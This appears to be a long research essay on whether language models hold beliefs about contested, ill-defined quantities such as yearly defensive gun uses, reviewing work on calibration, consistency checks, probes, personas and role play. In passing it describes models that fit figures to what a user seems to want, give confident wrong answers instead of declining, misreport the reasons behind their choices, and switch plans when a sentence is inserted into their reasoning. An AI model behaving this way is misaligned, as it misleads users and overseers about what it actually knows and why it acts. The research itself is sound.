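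A pass would mean less here than in medicine, because the model might answer both questions from a vague impression of how rural the county is, without estimating anything. In the medical experiments, such a model would probably fail the first test, because two rough readings of one impression contain more information about the patient than either does alone. That test can't be run here because there are no outcomes to compare the answers with.

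The researcher can partly make up for it by changing the evidence, such as the number of burglaries in a county. If the stated estimate falls, the recommendation should become weaker, or stay the same if the change is too small to matter. She also has to write the same definition into both prompts and choose decisions that depend on the number. If the course is worth paying for whether the county had 50 defensive gun uses or 5,000, she can't tell from the recommendation what the model thinks the number is.

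### Bets against the stated odds

*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger gap between the probabilities models state and the bets they make. Seven models estimated how likely various events were, using questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and then bet on the same events at the market's odds.

If a model gives an event a probability of 0.7, it should buy a 60-cent ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens, because the expected gain is 10 cents. A 40-cent ticket that pays a dollar if the event doesn't happen has an expected loss of 10 cents. None of the models tested chose the better bet, judged by their own stated probabilities, more than 79 percent of the time, and several, including the GPT models, chose the worse one more often than not. Most of the models could bet correctly on a fair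 coin, so misunderstanding the task doesn't explain the errors.

The betting prompt included the market's price, which might lead a sensible forecaster to revise her view towards the market. But moving from 0.7 towards 0.6 is a reason to bet less on the event, not to bet against it. The directions of each model's bets were also consistent across two different goals, one of which rewarded caution, with a correlation of about 85 to 90 percent. Something fairly steady other than the model's stated probability was therefore guiding its bets.

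These models are older, and Smolin and Wilder found much better results for newer ones, though their bets didn't involve a market price. The older result still shows why researchers have to test whether a model's choices are consistent and, separately, whether a number guides them. A researcher who looked only at the bets would have found them consistent and might have inferred the wrong belief.

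### Superficial belief

A model's choices can also depend consistently on something other than the reason it gives. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had four families of smaller models choose between two invented options, such as two drugs. The prompt rated each drug low, medium or high on four attributes, including efficacy and safety. The researchers then fitted a formula that gives each attribute a fixed weight.

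Suppose a model's weights are 1.2 for efficacy and 0.8 for safety. Drug A is one level better on efficacy, drug B is two levels better on safety, and they are otherwise equal. Efficacy then contributes 1.2 for A, and safety contributes 1.6 for B. The formula predicts that the model will choose B about 60 percent of the time, with safety as the deciding attribute.

Formulas of this kind predicted 80.4 percent of choices in new cases. But the attribute the models named as most important matched the one the formula weighted most only 61.0 percent of the time. Some, but not all, of the mismatches were close calls between two attributes. In 314 cases where the two attributes differed, Freedman and Toni removed one attribute at a time from the prompt. Removing the formula's attribute changed the choice in 59 percent of cases, while removing the one the model named changed it in 36 percent.

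Freedman and Toni interpret this as evidence of "superficial belief", a notion they take from Schwitzgebel's account of belief as a pattern in behaviour. The models act as though they have priorities, but can only partly report them. Freedman and Toni keep the claim modest because the priorities vary somewhat with the wording, and because the experiments covered only simple, artificial choices.

The priorities are about what matters in a decision, whereas an estimate of defensive gun uses is about how many events occurred. But a model can misreport a number's role in the same way, for example by citing 400,000 defensive gun uses to support advice it would have given anyway.

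### The belief–action gap in an agent

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b as it moved around a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The researchers used probes to estimate what the model represented about its position, the key and the door, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each situation. The belief–action gap is the expected value of the best move, given the probes' estimate, minus the expected value of the move the model made.

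For example, suppose the probes give a probability of 0.8 to the model being next to the door. Moving right is worth 10 if the model is there and 0 if it isn't, while moving up is worth 5 in either case. Moving right has an expected value of 8, so a model that moves up has a gap of 3.

The gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 when it could reason first. This apparent improvement is uncertain because the values that the researchers inferred for the model predicted only 29 percent of its moves before reasoning and 45 percent after it. Guessing among four directions would get 25 percent. If the researchers are wrong about what the model values, a move that looks inconsistent with its beliefs may be consistent with them.

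The model's direct reports don't depend on those inferred values. In three cases that Okcu and colleagues describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction but still moved that way. They also looked at 682 points during reasoning where the model's preferred move changed. At least one of its six reports about the current situation switched between right and wrong at only 14 of these points, so changes in its reports explain few of its changes of plan.

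Inserted text had a much stronger effect. When the researchers added a sentence to the model's reasoning stating that its second-choice move was correct, the model always switched to that move if its preferred move had a probability below 0.7. Even when that probability was 0.95 or more, it switched 62.5 percent of the time. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in fewer than 10 percent of cases.

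### Numbers that the prompt supplies

A number in a prompt can guide a model's choices in much the same way. If a user writes "assume that there are 2.5 million defensive gun uses a year" and asks for advice, the model may reason correctly from that figure to a recommendation. The number would guide its choices within that conversation, but the model might only be accepting it in Bratman's sense, as the builder accepted a cost for her quotation.

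Being supplied in the prompt shouldn't disqualify a number, because people come to believe most statistics by being told them. The researcher can find out more by changing the number and its source. If the recommendation follows 65,000 as readily as 2.5 million, and an anonymous leaflet as readily as a government survey, the model is probably just doing what the prompt asks. If it accepts the survey's figure but objects that the leaflet's is implausibly high, it is comparing the number with other information it has stored or worked out. She can also end the exercise and ask about something the assumption was never meant to cover. A figure the model believes should still affect its answer there, unlike one it merely accepted for the exercise.

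### Two budgets and two definitions

A basic requirement for Yamin and colleagues is that beliefs about the same state of the world do not change with the stakes. Decision theorists call this prize independence. When a quantity is ill-defined, it is hard to say whether two decisions concern the same state.

Suppose a city asks a model, in separate conversations, how many police officers and how many counsellors it needs to deal with domestic abuse. (All the figures here are invented.) The prompts state that an officer can handle 150 cases a year and a counsellor can see 200 people. The model recommends 20 officers and 40 counsellors. Working backwards gives

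20 × 150 = 3,000

40 × 200 = 8,000

The calculation depends on the stated caseloads. Without them, 20 officers could equally mean 6,000 cases at 300 each.

If both figures estimate how many people suffered domestic abuse last year, the model has contradicted itself. But the two decisions call for different definitions of abuse. Police officers mostly need to know how many people a partner assaulted, because those are the cases they can investigate as violent crimes. A counselling service also needs to count people whose partners threatened them or controlled their money but never hit them. A human adviser who used 3,000 for the police budget and 8,000 for the counselling budget would be doing her job properly.

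To test whether the model is doing the same, the researcher can write one definition into both prompts. If the prompts say to count only assaults, both budgets should imply about 3,000 people, and if they include threats and control, both should imply about 8,000. (The officers would then have duties they don't normally have, but the estimate could still be calculated from the budget.) If the police budget keeps implying 3,000 and the counselling budget 8,000 whatever the definition, the numbers come from the type of budget rather than from any count of people.

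Evidence should also affect the two estimates differently. If a reliable survey finds that far more people than expected have partners who control their money but don't assault them, the model should recommend more counsellors but the same number of officers. If the survey finds more assaults than expected, the model should recommend more of both, because the broader definition also includes assaults.

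A model can also misuse several definitions by choosing whichever one suits the conclusion. The researcher can check for this by keeping the decision the same and changing which answer the user seems to want. For example, a city's police unit deals with the same cases whether the city is considering expanding the unit or cutting it. A model that uses 8,000 for a user who favours expansion and 3,000 for one who favours cuts is fitting the number to the user.

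If the model passes these checks, the researcher has good reason to say that its choices depend on two estimates, of how many people a partner assaulted and how many suffered abuse in the wider sense. She has no grounds for saying that it also has a single estimate for "domestic abuse", since neither budget required one.

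## What can calibration mean when nothing settles the answer?

A model can base every budget on the same estimate and still be far too sure of it. Measuring its calibration requires checking which of its claims turned out true, and nobody can do that for an ill-defined quantity.

### Probabilities and intervals

A forecaster is calibrated if 90 percent of the claims to which she gives a probability of 0.9 are true, and likewise for every other probability she uses. To measure how far she falls short, researchers sort her claims into groups by the probability she gave, and average the gaps between stated probability and actual frequency:

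ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · |share true in group m − average probability in group m|

Here n_m is the number of claims in group m, n is the total number, and ECE stands for expected calibration error. The Brier score, which also serves as a basis for paying forecasters, compares each probability p_i with its own outcome o_i, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false:

Brier = (1/n) Σ_i (p_i − o_i)²

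Lower scores are better on both measures. Suppose that, for each of 100 counties, three forecasters say how likely it is that burglaries rose last year. Burglaries rose in 45 of the 50 urban counties and 5 of the 50 rural ones.

| Forecaster | Urban counties | Rural counties | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the base rate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Informed | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 |
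| Overconfident | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The overconfident forecaster is miscalibrated, but she obviously has beliefs about the counties, most of them true, so calibration isn't necessary for belief. It isn't sufficient either. The forecaster who always states the base rate, the share of all counties where burglaries rose, is perfectly calibrated, but her answers show no view about any particular county.

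Li and colleagues point out that a system can be calibrated without being consistent, because calibration is an average over many cases. For example, a system could give a probability of 0.5 to both a true claim and a false one, then give 0 to the negation of the true claim and 1 to the negation of the false one. Both sets of answers are perfectly calibrated. But the probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 1, and here they add up to 0.5 for the true claim and 1.5 for the false one.

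For numerical estimates, the counterpart of calibration is coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value. A forecaster's 95 percent intervals should contain it 95 percent of the time. Anyone can reach high coverage by giving very wide intervals, so researchers often use the Winkler score, which adds a penalty for misses to the interval's width. Lower scores are better. For a 95 percent interval, the penalty is 40 times the distance by which the interval misses. If a county had 1,300 burglaries, the interval from 800 to 1,200 scores 400 + 40 × 100 = 4,400. The interval from 500 to 1,500 contains the true value, so its score is just its width, 1,000.

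Language models have done badly on such tests. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked several models for rough numerical estimates and found that their 99 percent intervals contained the answer only 65 percent of the time on average. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models for population statistics on health, personality and the labour market. The models' 95 percent intervals contained the true value between 9 and 44 percent of the time. Larger models gave more accurate estimates, but extra reasoning did not consistently help.

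These failures don't show that the models had no beliefs about the statistics, just as overconfidence doesn't show that a person has none. Epstein and colleagues suggest that models behave as if they sample from only part of the distribution they have inferred, neglecting its tails. If so, a model could have a reasonable estimate but report far too little uncertainty about it.

### Contested claims and the number of stars

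Both the Brier score and the calibration error need an outcome for every claim. Suppose a model gives "there were more than one million defensive gun uses" a probability of 0.3. Using the criminologist's three counts, the claim is true under the broad definition, giving a squared error of 0.49, and false under the other two, giving a squared error of 0.09. An interval from 300,000 to 600,000 contains the middle count of 500,000 but not the narrow or broad count. Accuracy also requires a correct answer to compare against.

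Herrmann and Levinstein exclude contested claims from accuracy tests for this reason. For a good test item, researchers must know the truth and be confident that the model does or should believe it. "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" and "most people won't benefit from taking multi-vitamins" both fail because people dispute them or interpret them differently. Herrmann and Levinstein regret this because they would like to know what models think about such questions.

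They do suggest adding some claims about which no model could reasonably have a firm belief, such as that the Milky Way contains an even number of stars. A sensible credence is 0.5, because there is no reason to favour even over odd. If a probe reads 0.95 from a model's hidden states, either the model is overconfident or the probe isn't measuring its credence. The researcher can conclude this without knowing whether the number is even.

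The number of stars is slightly ill-defined, since astronomers would have to decide whether to count objects that are still forming. But 0.5 is a sensible credence that the number is even, whichever objects they include. "The number of defensive gun uses was even" would be a good test item for the same reason. "There were more than one million defensive gun uses" would be a poor one, because the right credence depends on the definition. A high reading could mean that the model is overconfident, or that it has assumed the broad definition and is right to be sure.

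### Outcomes borrowed from other questions

Researchers can still test a model on questions that can be settled, and hope that its record carries over to those that can't. If its intervals for recorded crimes, gun ownership and hospital admissions are much too narrow, a method called conformal prediction can use that record to correct new intervals. The researcher calculates how much she would have had to widen each old interval to include the true value, then widens new intervals by a factor that would have been enough for about 95 percent of the old ones. If that factor is six, an interval of 350,000 to 450,000 defensive gun uses becomes one of 100,000 to 700,000. Hobor and colleagues restored the intended coverage this way on their own questions, as did Epstein and colleagues on theirs.

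The correction assumes that the model's errors on the new question are like its errors on the old ones. That is doubtful even for a well-defined quantity that nobody has measured, because the old questions are ones somebody has measured, and the model may have read the answers in training. For an ill-defined quantity, the old errors also don't measure the spread between definitions, because each was a distance from a true value. The stretched interval might be fair for the middle definition, but the researcher can't determine from past errors whether it should also reach 2.5 million.

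A defined stand-in, such as the government survey's next estimate, does provide an outcome to score predictions against. To apply the result to defensive gun uses, the researcher has to assume that the survey uses the definition she cares about and that its errors are small or well understood. Critics of the survey reject both assumptions. The test can also be too easy. The survey's estimates hardly changed between 1987 and 2021, so a model could do well by giving roughly the same figure as last time, which would show only that it can predict what the survey will publish.

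Revisions of official figures can also serve as outcomes. Statistical agencies often publish an early estimate, of employment for example, and correct it when fuller data arrive. Before the correction appears, a researcher could ask a model for a 95 percent interval for the revised figure. This tests beliefs about employment only if revisions bring the figure closer to the truth, and they may not if the early and later versions share an error. For example, if people conceal an activity from the agency, their late responses will omit it too.

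Revisions can also change the definition. In 2013 the US government began counting spending on research and development as investment, which also raised its figures for gross domestic product in earlier years. A model whose interval was right under the old definition could have missed the revised figure and looked overconfident. The government had good reasons for the change, but it was a choice about what to count as well as a correction.

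Where there are no official figures to revise, judging a model's calibration by the spread of expert estimates assumes that experts disagree because they are uncertain about the same quantity, and that their estimates scatter around the truth. If six researchers in ten put defensive gun uses above one million, a model that gives the claim a probability of 0.6 might seem well calibrated. But suppose those six use the broad definition, the other four use the narrow one, and all ten agree on the count under each definition. Then nobody is uncertain about the incidents, and 0.6 is only the share of researchers who use the broad definition.

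Experts can also agree too closely, since many rely on the same few surveys. If a model's answers match theirs, that may show only that the model has learned from the literature, as with the repeated figure of 2.5 million.

### Human ratings as the truth

Researchers who use language models to score social concepts often face this problem, and they usually treat people's ratings as the outcome. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (Wang, Deng and Yang, 2026) does so for 14 concepts, including politeness, hate speech, funniness and argument quality. Eight models scored texts, mostly on a scale from 0 to 100, and a score counted as correct if it fell within a set tolerance of the human rating, such as 10 points. The researchers also obtained a confidence for each score, usually by asking the model how likely its score was to be close enough.

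Confidence matched correctness poorly in every model. GPT-5-mini's ranking of the texts agreed best with the human raters' ranking, with a correlation of 0.605, but its calibration error was 0.466, meaning its stated confidence was off by about 47 percentage points on average. A small Qwen model had the lowest calibration error, 0.180, when the researchers calculated its confidence from the probabilities of the tokens in its score. Its ranking agreed less well with the human raters' ranking, with a correlation of 0.427.

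Poor calibration can distort research. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5-nano judge whether about 4,000 sentences from the US central bank's meeting minutes favoured tighter or looser monetary policy, then estimated how the bank's stance moved with inflation. The slope was 0.0855 with human labels and 0.0477 with the model's. Keeping only the sentences on which the model's confidence was above 90 made the estimate worse, lowering the slope to 0.0261.

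Wang and colleagues reduced the calibration error by fitting a formula that converts stated confidence into actual success rates. GPT-5-mini's average error across nine datasets fell from 0.533 to 0.031. But with most such formulas, the corrected confidences tended to bunch near the base rate, which made the model much more like the forecaster who says 0.5 for every county. They prefer a correction that preserves the differences between cases, but their results give it little support. It left GPT-5-mini with a Brier score of 0.249, and anyone can score 0.25 by saying 50 percent every time.

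What the models were wrong about depends on what the ratings measure. The instructions for politeness describe the two ends of the scale and otherwise ask for "intuitive judgment". Another group of raters, with different manners, might give 70 to a message that these raters gave 50. A model that rates it 70 with great confidence would be wrong by these raters' standard but right by the other group's. The study shows that models can't predict how close they will come to these raters' answers. To conclude that they are overconfident about politeness itself, we have to assume that these raters' judgements settle what is polite.

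That assumption is more plausible for politeness than for the number of defensive gun uses. Whether a message is polite depends at least partly on how people take it, so a panel's reaction is relevant evidence and perhaps part of what makes the message polite. A panel's opinion about defensive gun uses has no effect on how many there were.

### Consistency in place of outcomes

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to evaluate forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. They checked whether a model's probabilities for related events were consistent with each other, then used resolved questions to test whether more consistent models were also more accurate.

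That depended on the check. The most informative one concerned conditional probabilities, which should satisfy

P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B)

On questions from forecasting sites, the correlation between a model's violations of this rule and its Brier score was 0.92, and on questions written from news articles it was 0.71. Violations were measured by the guaranteed profit a trader could make from the inconsistency. The models' error rates on a general knowledge test correlated with their Brier scores at only 0.55 and 0.38. Checking that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1 was much less reliable, with a correlation of 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second, where models that were more consistent about negation tended to forecast worse.

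A model that answers 50 percent to everything passes the negation check perfectly. It fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25 and the model answers 0.5 for both events together. Paleka and colleagues think that passing many different checks would be difficult without a consistent picture of the world.

The researchers also tried to improve GPT-4o mini's forecasts with a program that asked it several related questions and adjusted its answers to make them more consistent. Consistency improved on the checks the program used, but not reliably on other checks, and the forecasts did not reliably become more accurate. Consistency and accuracy may therefore be correlated mainly because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. If developers trained a model to pass the checks, passing them could stop being a sign of accuracy.

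To use such checks on defensive gun uses, a researcher has to assume that consistency goes with accuracy there too. Paleka and colleagues established this link on a limited set of models, most of them from 2024, and discarded questions without clear rules for deciding the outcome. They also built 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by the end of 2028, when the link can be tested over a longer period. No such date exists for a claim that lacks a definition. A model might also satisfy all the checks by using the broad definition throughout, but that would be no reason to prefer its total to one based on the narrow definition. The checks become more useful once the researcher states a definition, because the model's count can then be right or wrong.

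### Guessing and declining

A model can also decline to answer, and how readily it does so affects what its numbers are worth as evidence. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by an independent evaluation firm, consists of difficult factual questions from fields such as law, health and business. Its "hallucination rate" is

incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

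so it covers only the questions that the model failed to get right, and measures how often it gave a wrong answer to them instead of holding back.

The rate varies widely among leading models. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, although only Claude Fable 5.2 answered a larger share of questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra.

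Knowing more and guessing less are separate achievements. The test's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. Argon got 48 percent right and about 2 percent wrong, for a net score of 46. Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48. Of the questions it didn't get right, it answered 50 percent wrongly and declined the rest, which implies that it got about 65 percent of all questions right and 17 percent wrong.

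When it launched the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) blamed the way other tests award marks. If a wrong answer costs nothing, a guess with a 5 percent chance of being right is worth 0.05 points and silence is worth none, so models and the laboratories that train them have a reason to attempt everything. If a wrong answer costs a point, a guess with probability p of being right is worth

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

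which is positive only when p is above one half.

Suppose a model always gives a figure when it has an estimate, and otherwise gives one at its hallucination rate. Argon would then be 25 times as likely to give a figure with an estimate as without one (1 / 0.04). For GPT-6.2 Astra, the ratio would be about 1.7 (1 / 0.59), so a figure from it would be very little evidence that it had an estimate.

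This calculation probably overstates the contrast. A wrong answer can come from a false belief or a guess, and the rate doesn't distinguish between them. The test's questions also have known answers, so a model's habits may differ when a user asks about something disputed. For defensive gun uses, a good reply might decline to give one total and offer an estimate for each of several definitions. A researcher would learn more about the model's beliefs from that reply than from a confident "400,000".

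## Whose belief would it be?

Suppose a model puts yearly defensive gun uses at 90,000 in a conversation about crime victims and at 2 million in one about scaring off prowlers, and is consistent within each conversation. If the believer is the model as a whole, it has either contradicted itself or used two definitions. If each conversation has its own believer, two believers have given different answers, as two people might. The believers might also be characters the model plays, or perhaps only the researchers who published the figures believe them.

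### The weights, the hardware and the conversation

The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that the belief would belong to the conversation. He writes about quasi-beliefs, which a system has if an observer can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. Using this term, he can ask who has the quasi-beliefs without first settling whether language models have real minds.

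Beckmann and Butlin (2026) report in *Where is the Mind?* that Chalmers gives three reasons why he doesn't think the believer is the model, meaning the weights and the calculation they define. The model is an abstract object, which need not be running anywhere. It doesn't change during a conversation, whereas a believer should change when it learns something. And it behaves so differently in different conversations that no coherent set of beliefs describes it. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because a company may process one message of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip can work on many conversations at once. Chalmers therefore attributes beliefs to the thread, the series of computations that carry on one conversation wherever they run. On his view, a thread continues even if the service switches models partway through, for example to answer a hard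 question.

Beckmann and Butlin think that if one model takes over from another partway through a text, a new mind takes over too. Much of what a model's attention heads carry forward from earlier tokens never appears in the text. In a Llama model with 70 billion weights, the calculation at the 101st token draws on 64,000 connections to earlier tokens. In one experiment, Claude was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and its hidden states represented "rabbit" before it wrote the first word of the second line. If a second model took over after that line's opening words, "His hunger", it would receive only the text so far and might work towards "habit" instead.

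A definition can be lost just as easily. Suppose the first model answers "about 90,000". Its hidden states represent the narrow definition, but it doesn't write the definition down. The second model gets the figure without the definition, and may treat it as the number of times anyone showed a gun. When a quantity is ill-defined, the meaning of a number can therefore change within a conversation.

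Jonathan Birch doubts that there is any lasting believer. He argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect the steps of the computation, so the partner in the conversation is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention connections also link the steps. Keeling and Street also reject his conclusion in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026), and defend the idea that the characters people talk to could have minds.

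### Role play

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, deny that the underlying model has beliefs of its own, even simulated ones. A pretrained model continues a conversation as a person who fitted the opening description would. It keeps a range of characters open and narrows the range as the conversation goes on, unlike an actor who has studied a single part in advance.

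Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, and which names France as the champions. They describe the model as playing a truthful, knowledgeable person, who would have believed this in 2018, and wouldn't say that the model itself believes it. To tell this kind of error from invention, users can regenerate the answer many times. A character speaking "in good faith" will keep naming France, while a model that is making things up will give widely varying answers. A model repeating a memorised figure for defensive gun uses would also pass this test.

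Shevlin objects in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* that role play normally needs a player. An actor can portray an angry man convincingly because the actor has real intentions and understands anger. If nothing in a language model has beliefs, something else must explain why the performance succeeds. One candidate is that the model stitches together patterns from human writing, much as players of a Surrealist game each add to a drawing after seeing only a fragment of it. Shevlin finds this plausible for early models, but less so for assistants that keep a steady character while they search the web and take in new information. Shanahan and colleagues were writing about models that had not been post-trained, and thought it unclear how far the role-play metaphor would hold for models that had.

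The dispute matters less for testing than it may seem, because someone who accepts the role-play view can still ask whether the character gives a consistent figure for defensive gun uses and whether its advice depends on that figure.

### Personas and what lies beneath them

Beckmann and Butlin think some characters are stable profiles that a model returns to in many contexts, such as the helpful assistant that post-training produces. They reserve the word "persona" for these. They cite Lu and colleagues, who had models play 275 roles and averaged the hidden states for each. In one model, four directions accounted for 70 percent of the variation among the roles. The most important direction ran from roles like teacher and librarian to roles like ghost and demon.

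Shifting a model along such directions changes its behaviour on many subjects at once. Beckmann and Butlin tried this on a conversation in which a model had begun to describe itself as a "ghost in the machine". They edited only what the model had stored from its own earlier replies, shifting it towards the assistant. When asked ten times who it was, the unedited model described itself as the ghost every time, while the edited model always called itself a language model.

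Because of these findings, Beckmann and Butlin add two candidates to their first, the running conversation. On the first new view, a mind is a stretch of one conversation with a single persona, so a change of persona brings a new mind. On the second, one mind is present wherever a given model adopts the same persona, in thousands of conversations at once. On both views, the believer has more coherent values than a conversation that changes persona halfway. With the first view, it is hard to explain why the new mind starts out with access to everything its predecessor represented. People said that Phineas Gage was "no longer Gage" after an iron rod went through his brain, but he kept his memories, and most accounts treat him as one person throughout. The difficulty with the second view is that one mind's conversations share no memories and can contradict each other. Beckmann and Butlin do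 not rule out any of the three candidates.

Probes offer some evidence about how far playing a role changes what a model believes. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had a Llama model play ten historical figures and five types of person from the past. They used probes to score false statements that the character would have accepted, such as Darwin's belief that an aether transmits light, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. Prompting and training on 300 answers in character both changed the model's answers but had little effect on the scores, which rose by only 0.05 after the training. A deeper kind of character training raised them by 0.12. The largest rise, 0.28, came from a kind of training that makes a model broadly malicious by giving it narrow examples of bad behaviour, and it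 appeared on claims such as denials of historical atrocities.

When a user objected to a false claim, the model with ordinary character training defended it 14 percent of the time, the deeply trained character 62 percent and the malicious model 56 percent. The deeply trained character defended its claims slightly more often than the malicious model, though its readings had risen less than half as much. How firmly a character defends a claim is therefore a poor guide to how far the probe's reading has moved.

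*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger changes. After a conversation in which Google's Gemma 3 seemed to discover that it was conscious, its readings reversed for questions about consciousness but mostly stayed the same for questions about basic science. When two copies of a model argued about consciousness in the text, the readings swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. Plainly fictional stories had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues interpret the swings as role play rather than changes in what the model believes.

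The two studies used different models, claims and ways of setting up the role, so it isn't clear why one found so much more movement. The second gives reason for caution about defensive gun uses, because a probe that classifies "more than one million" as true after the model has campaigned against gun laws for an hour may be detecting the campaigner's view rather than the model's. The researcher should also apply the probe in a new conversation, and again after the model has argued the other side. If the results change with the side, she can at most attribute the claim to the role.

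### One case, several trains of thought

Even without a change of persona, a model can reach different conclusions about the same case. Smolin and Wilder tested this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 in the same three domains where they had fitted a single degree of belief to many answers. For each of 30 cases per domain, they had each model write five separate passages of reasoning, without asking it to settle on a probability. They then asked for a probability five times after each passage, which gave 750 answers per model and domain.

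To see how much the passage mattered, they calculated the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in answers to one case that comes from differences between passages:

ICC = variance between passages / (variance between passages + variance within passages)

Suppose the model answers 0.2 or 0.4 equally often after one passage about a patient, and 0.4 or 0.6 equally often after another. The averages, 0.3 and 0.5, are each 0.1 from the overall average of 0.4, so the variance between passages is 0.1², or 0.01. Each answer is also 0.1 from its passage's average, so the variance within passages is also 0.01, and the ICC is 0.5. The ICC would be 1 if each passage always led to its own answer, and 0 if the passage made no difference.

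The real values were typically around 0.5, so about half the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which passage came first. In the example, "the model gives this patient a probability of 0.4" is true as an average, but it isn't what the model concludes after either passage. It is more accurate to say the model tends towards 0.4 and the probability in a particular conversation is 0.3.

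The model as a whole still matters. In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder collected all 16 of their reports and decisions after each of 20 passages per case. Answers given after one passage helped predict answers given after another, though answers given after the same passage usually predicted them better, sometimes by a wide margin. The ICC also doesn't measure how large the disagreement is. Answers of 0.38, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.42 would give the same ICC of 0.5 as the answers in the example, but most people would readily attribute a belief of about 0.4 to a model that varied so little.

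When a quantity is ill-defined, the passages may lead to different figures only because they use different definitions, so a researcher should repeat the experiment with the definition in the prompt. If the figures still differ by a factor of twenty, any belief belongs to the individual conversation.

### Reporting a figure and endorsing it

A lecturer who tells her class that Kleck and Gertz found 2.5 million defensive gun uses a year has reported a figure. She endorses it only if she also presents it as true. Speakers often leave out the source, and then "there are 2.5 million a year" can be either a report or an endorsement.

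The distinction between reporting a claim and believing it hardly matters for the capital of France, because the answer is Paris either way. When sources disagree by a factor of twenty, someone can report one figure while believing another or none. A language model has learned from both sentences that report claims and sentences that express beliefs. It may give "2.5 million" without the source only because many writers left the source out, in which case the belief would be Kleck and Gertz's.

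A puzzle that G. E. Moore described in 1942 offers a way to test assertion and belief separately. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could easily be true, since it can rain without the speaker knowing, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it. Someone who is only reading the sentence aloud does not, so it should not sound odd from them.

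*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether a speaker called Robin makes sense when she says, for instance, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." The models generally accepted such sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than outright contradictions, as people do. In another version, Robin reads the first half from a worksheet and adds the second half as her own comment. This raised acceptance by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned first and by 40 when they didn't. For ordinary sentences, the worksheet raised acceptance by only 6 and 15 points, respectively.

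Zheng and colleagues also asked the models what Robin would say in various situations. If she had good evidence that a skywalk was safe but believed it wasn't, most models expected her to follow her belief and call it unsafe. Yet when they were asked who might have said "it is safe, but I don't believe that", many accepted this same Robin as a possible speaker. Reasoning made such mismatches more common, and some models mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 percent of their reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, without working out what an assertion requires of the speaker.

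Robin is a third party, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models' own assertions express beliefs. A researcher could adapt it by making the model the speaker. In one set of conversations, she asks the model to state Kleck and Gertz's estimate. In another, she asks how many defensive gun uses there are under their definition. Whenever the model answers 2.5 million, she asks whether it accepts that figure as correct. The model can sensibly reject the figure in the first set, but doing so in the second produces Moore's absurdity. If it rejects the figure equally often in both, its unattributed answers commit it to no more than reading from a worksheet would. She should avoid the word "believe", because a model may have learned to deny having beliefs on any subject.

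### Asking for the experts' estimate and the model's own

A more direct approach is to put two questions in separate conversations, with the same definition and the same form of answer:

- "Counting only incidents in which a crime victim showed or fired a gun, what yearly total do experts on US gun use estimate? Give a range and a middle figure."
- "Counting only incidents in which a crime victim showed or fired a gun, what is your own best estimate of the yearly total, whether or not experts agree? Give a range and a middle figure."

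Both questions have to include the definition, or the first answer may mix several definitions while the second uses one. Suppose the middle figures are 800,000 and 200,000, and that they stay about there when the researcher repeats the questions. Then the model isn't returning one stored number for everything that mentions defensive gun use. But this doesn't establish that 200,000 is a belief. The words "your own" may lead the model to answer as an independent thinker would, by differing from the experts. The researcher can check by asking both questions about last year's official unemployment rate, where there is no reason to depart from the published figure. If the model's "own" estimate is lower there too, the gap probably comes from a habit of giving lower numbers when asked for its own estimate.

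Identical answers are no proof that the model is merely reporting, since people take most of their beliefs about statistics from experts too.

New evidence can distinguish the model's own estimate from its estimate of expert opinion better than the wording can. In both conversations, the researcher tells the model that a prominent new survey found 3 million incidents of the defined kind and that experts have accepted it, but that its director made up the data, which no other expert knows. The model's estimate of what experts believe should rise, and its own estimate should stay the same. She then describes a sound survey that found 50,000 incidents and that no expert has seen. Now only the model's own estimate should fall. A model that passes both tests tracks what experts think separately from how many incidents there were. To learn whether the model holds its own estimate beyond that conversation,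 she would have to start many new conversations without the invented surveys and check whether the figure returns to about 200,000.

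## What do the criteria say about contested social quantities?

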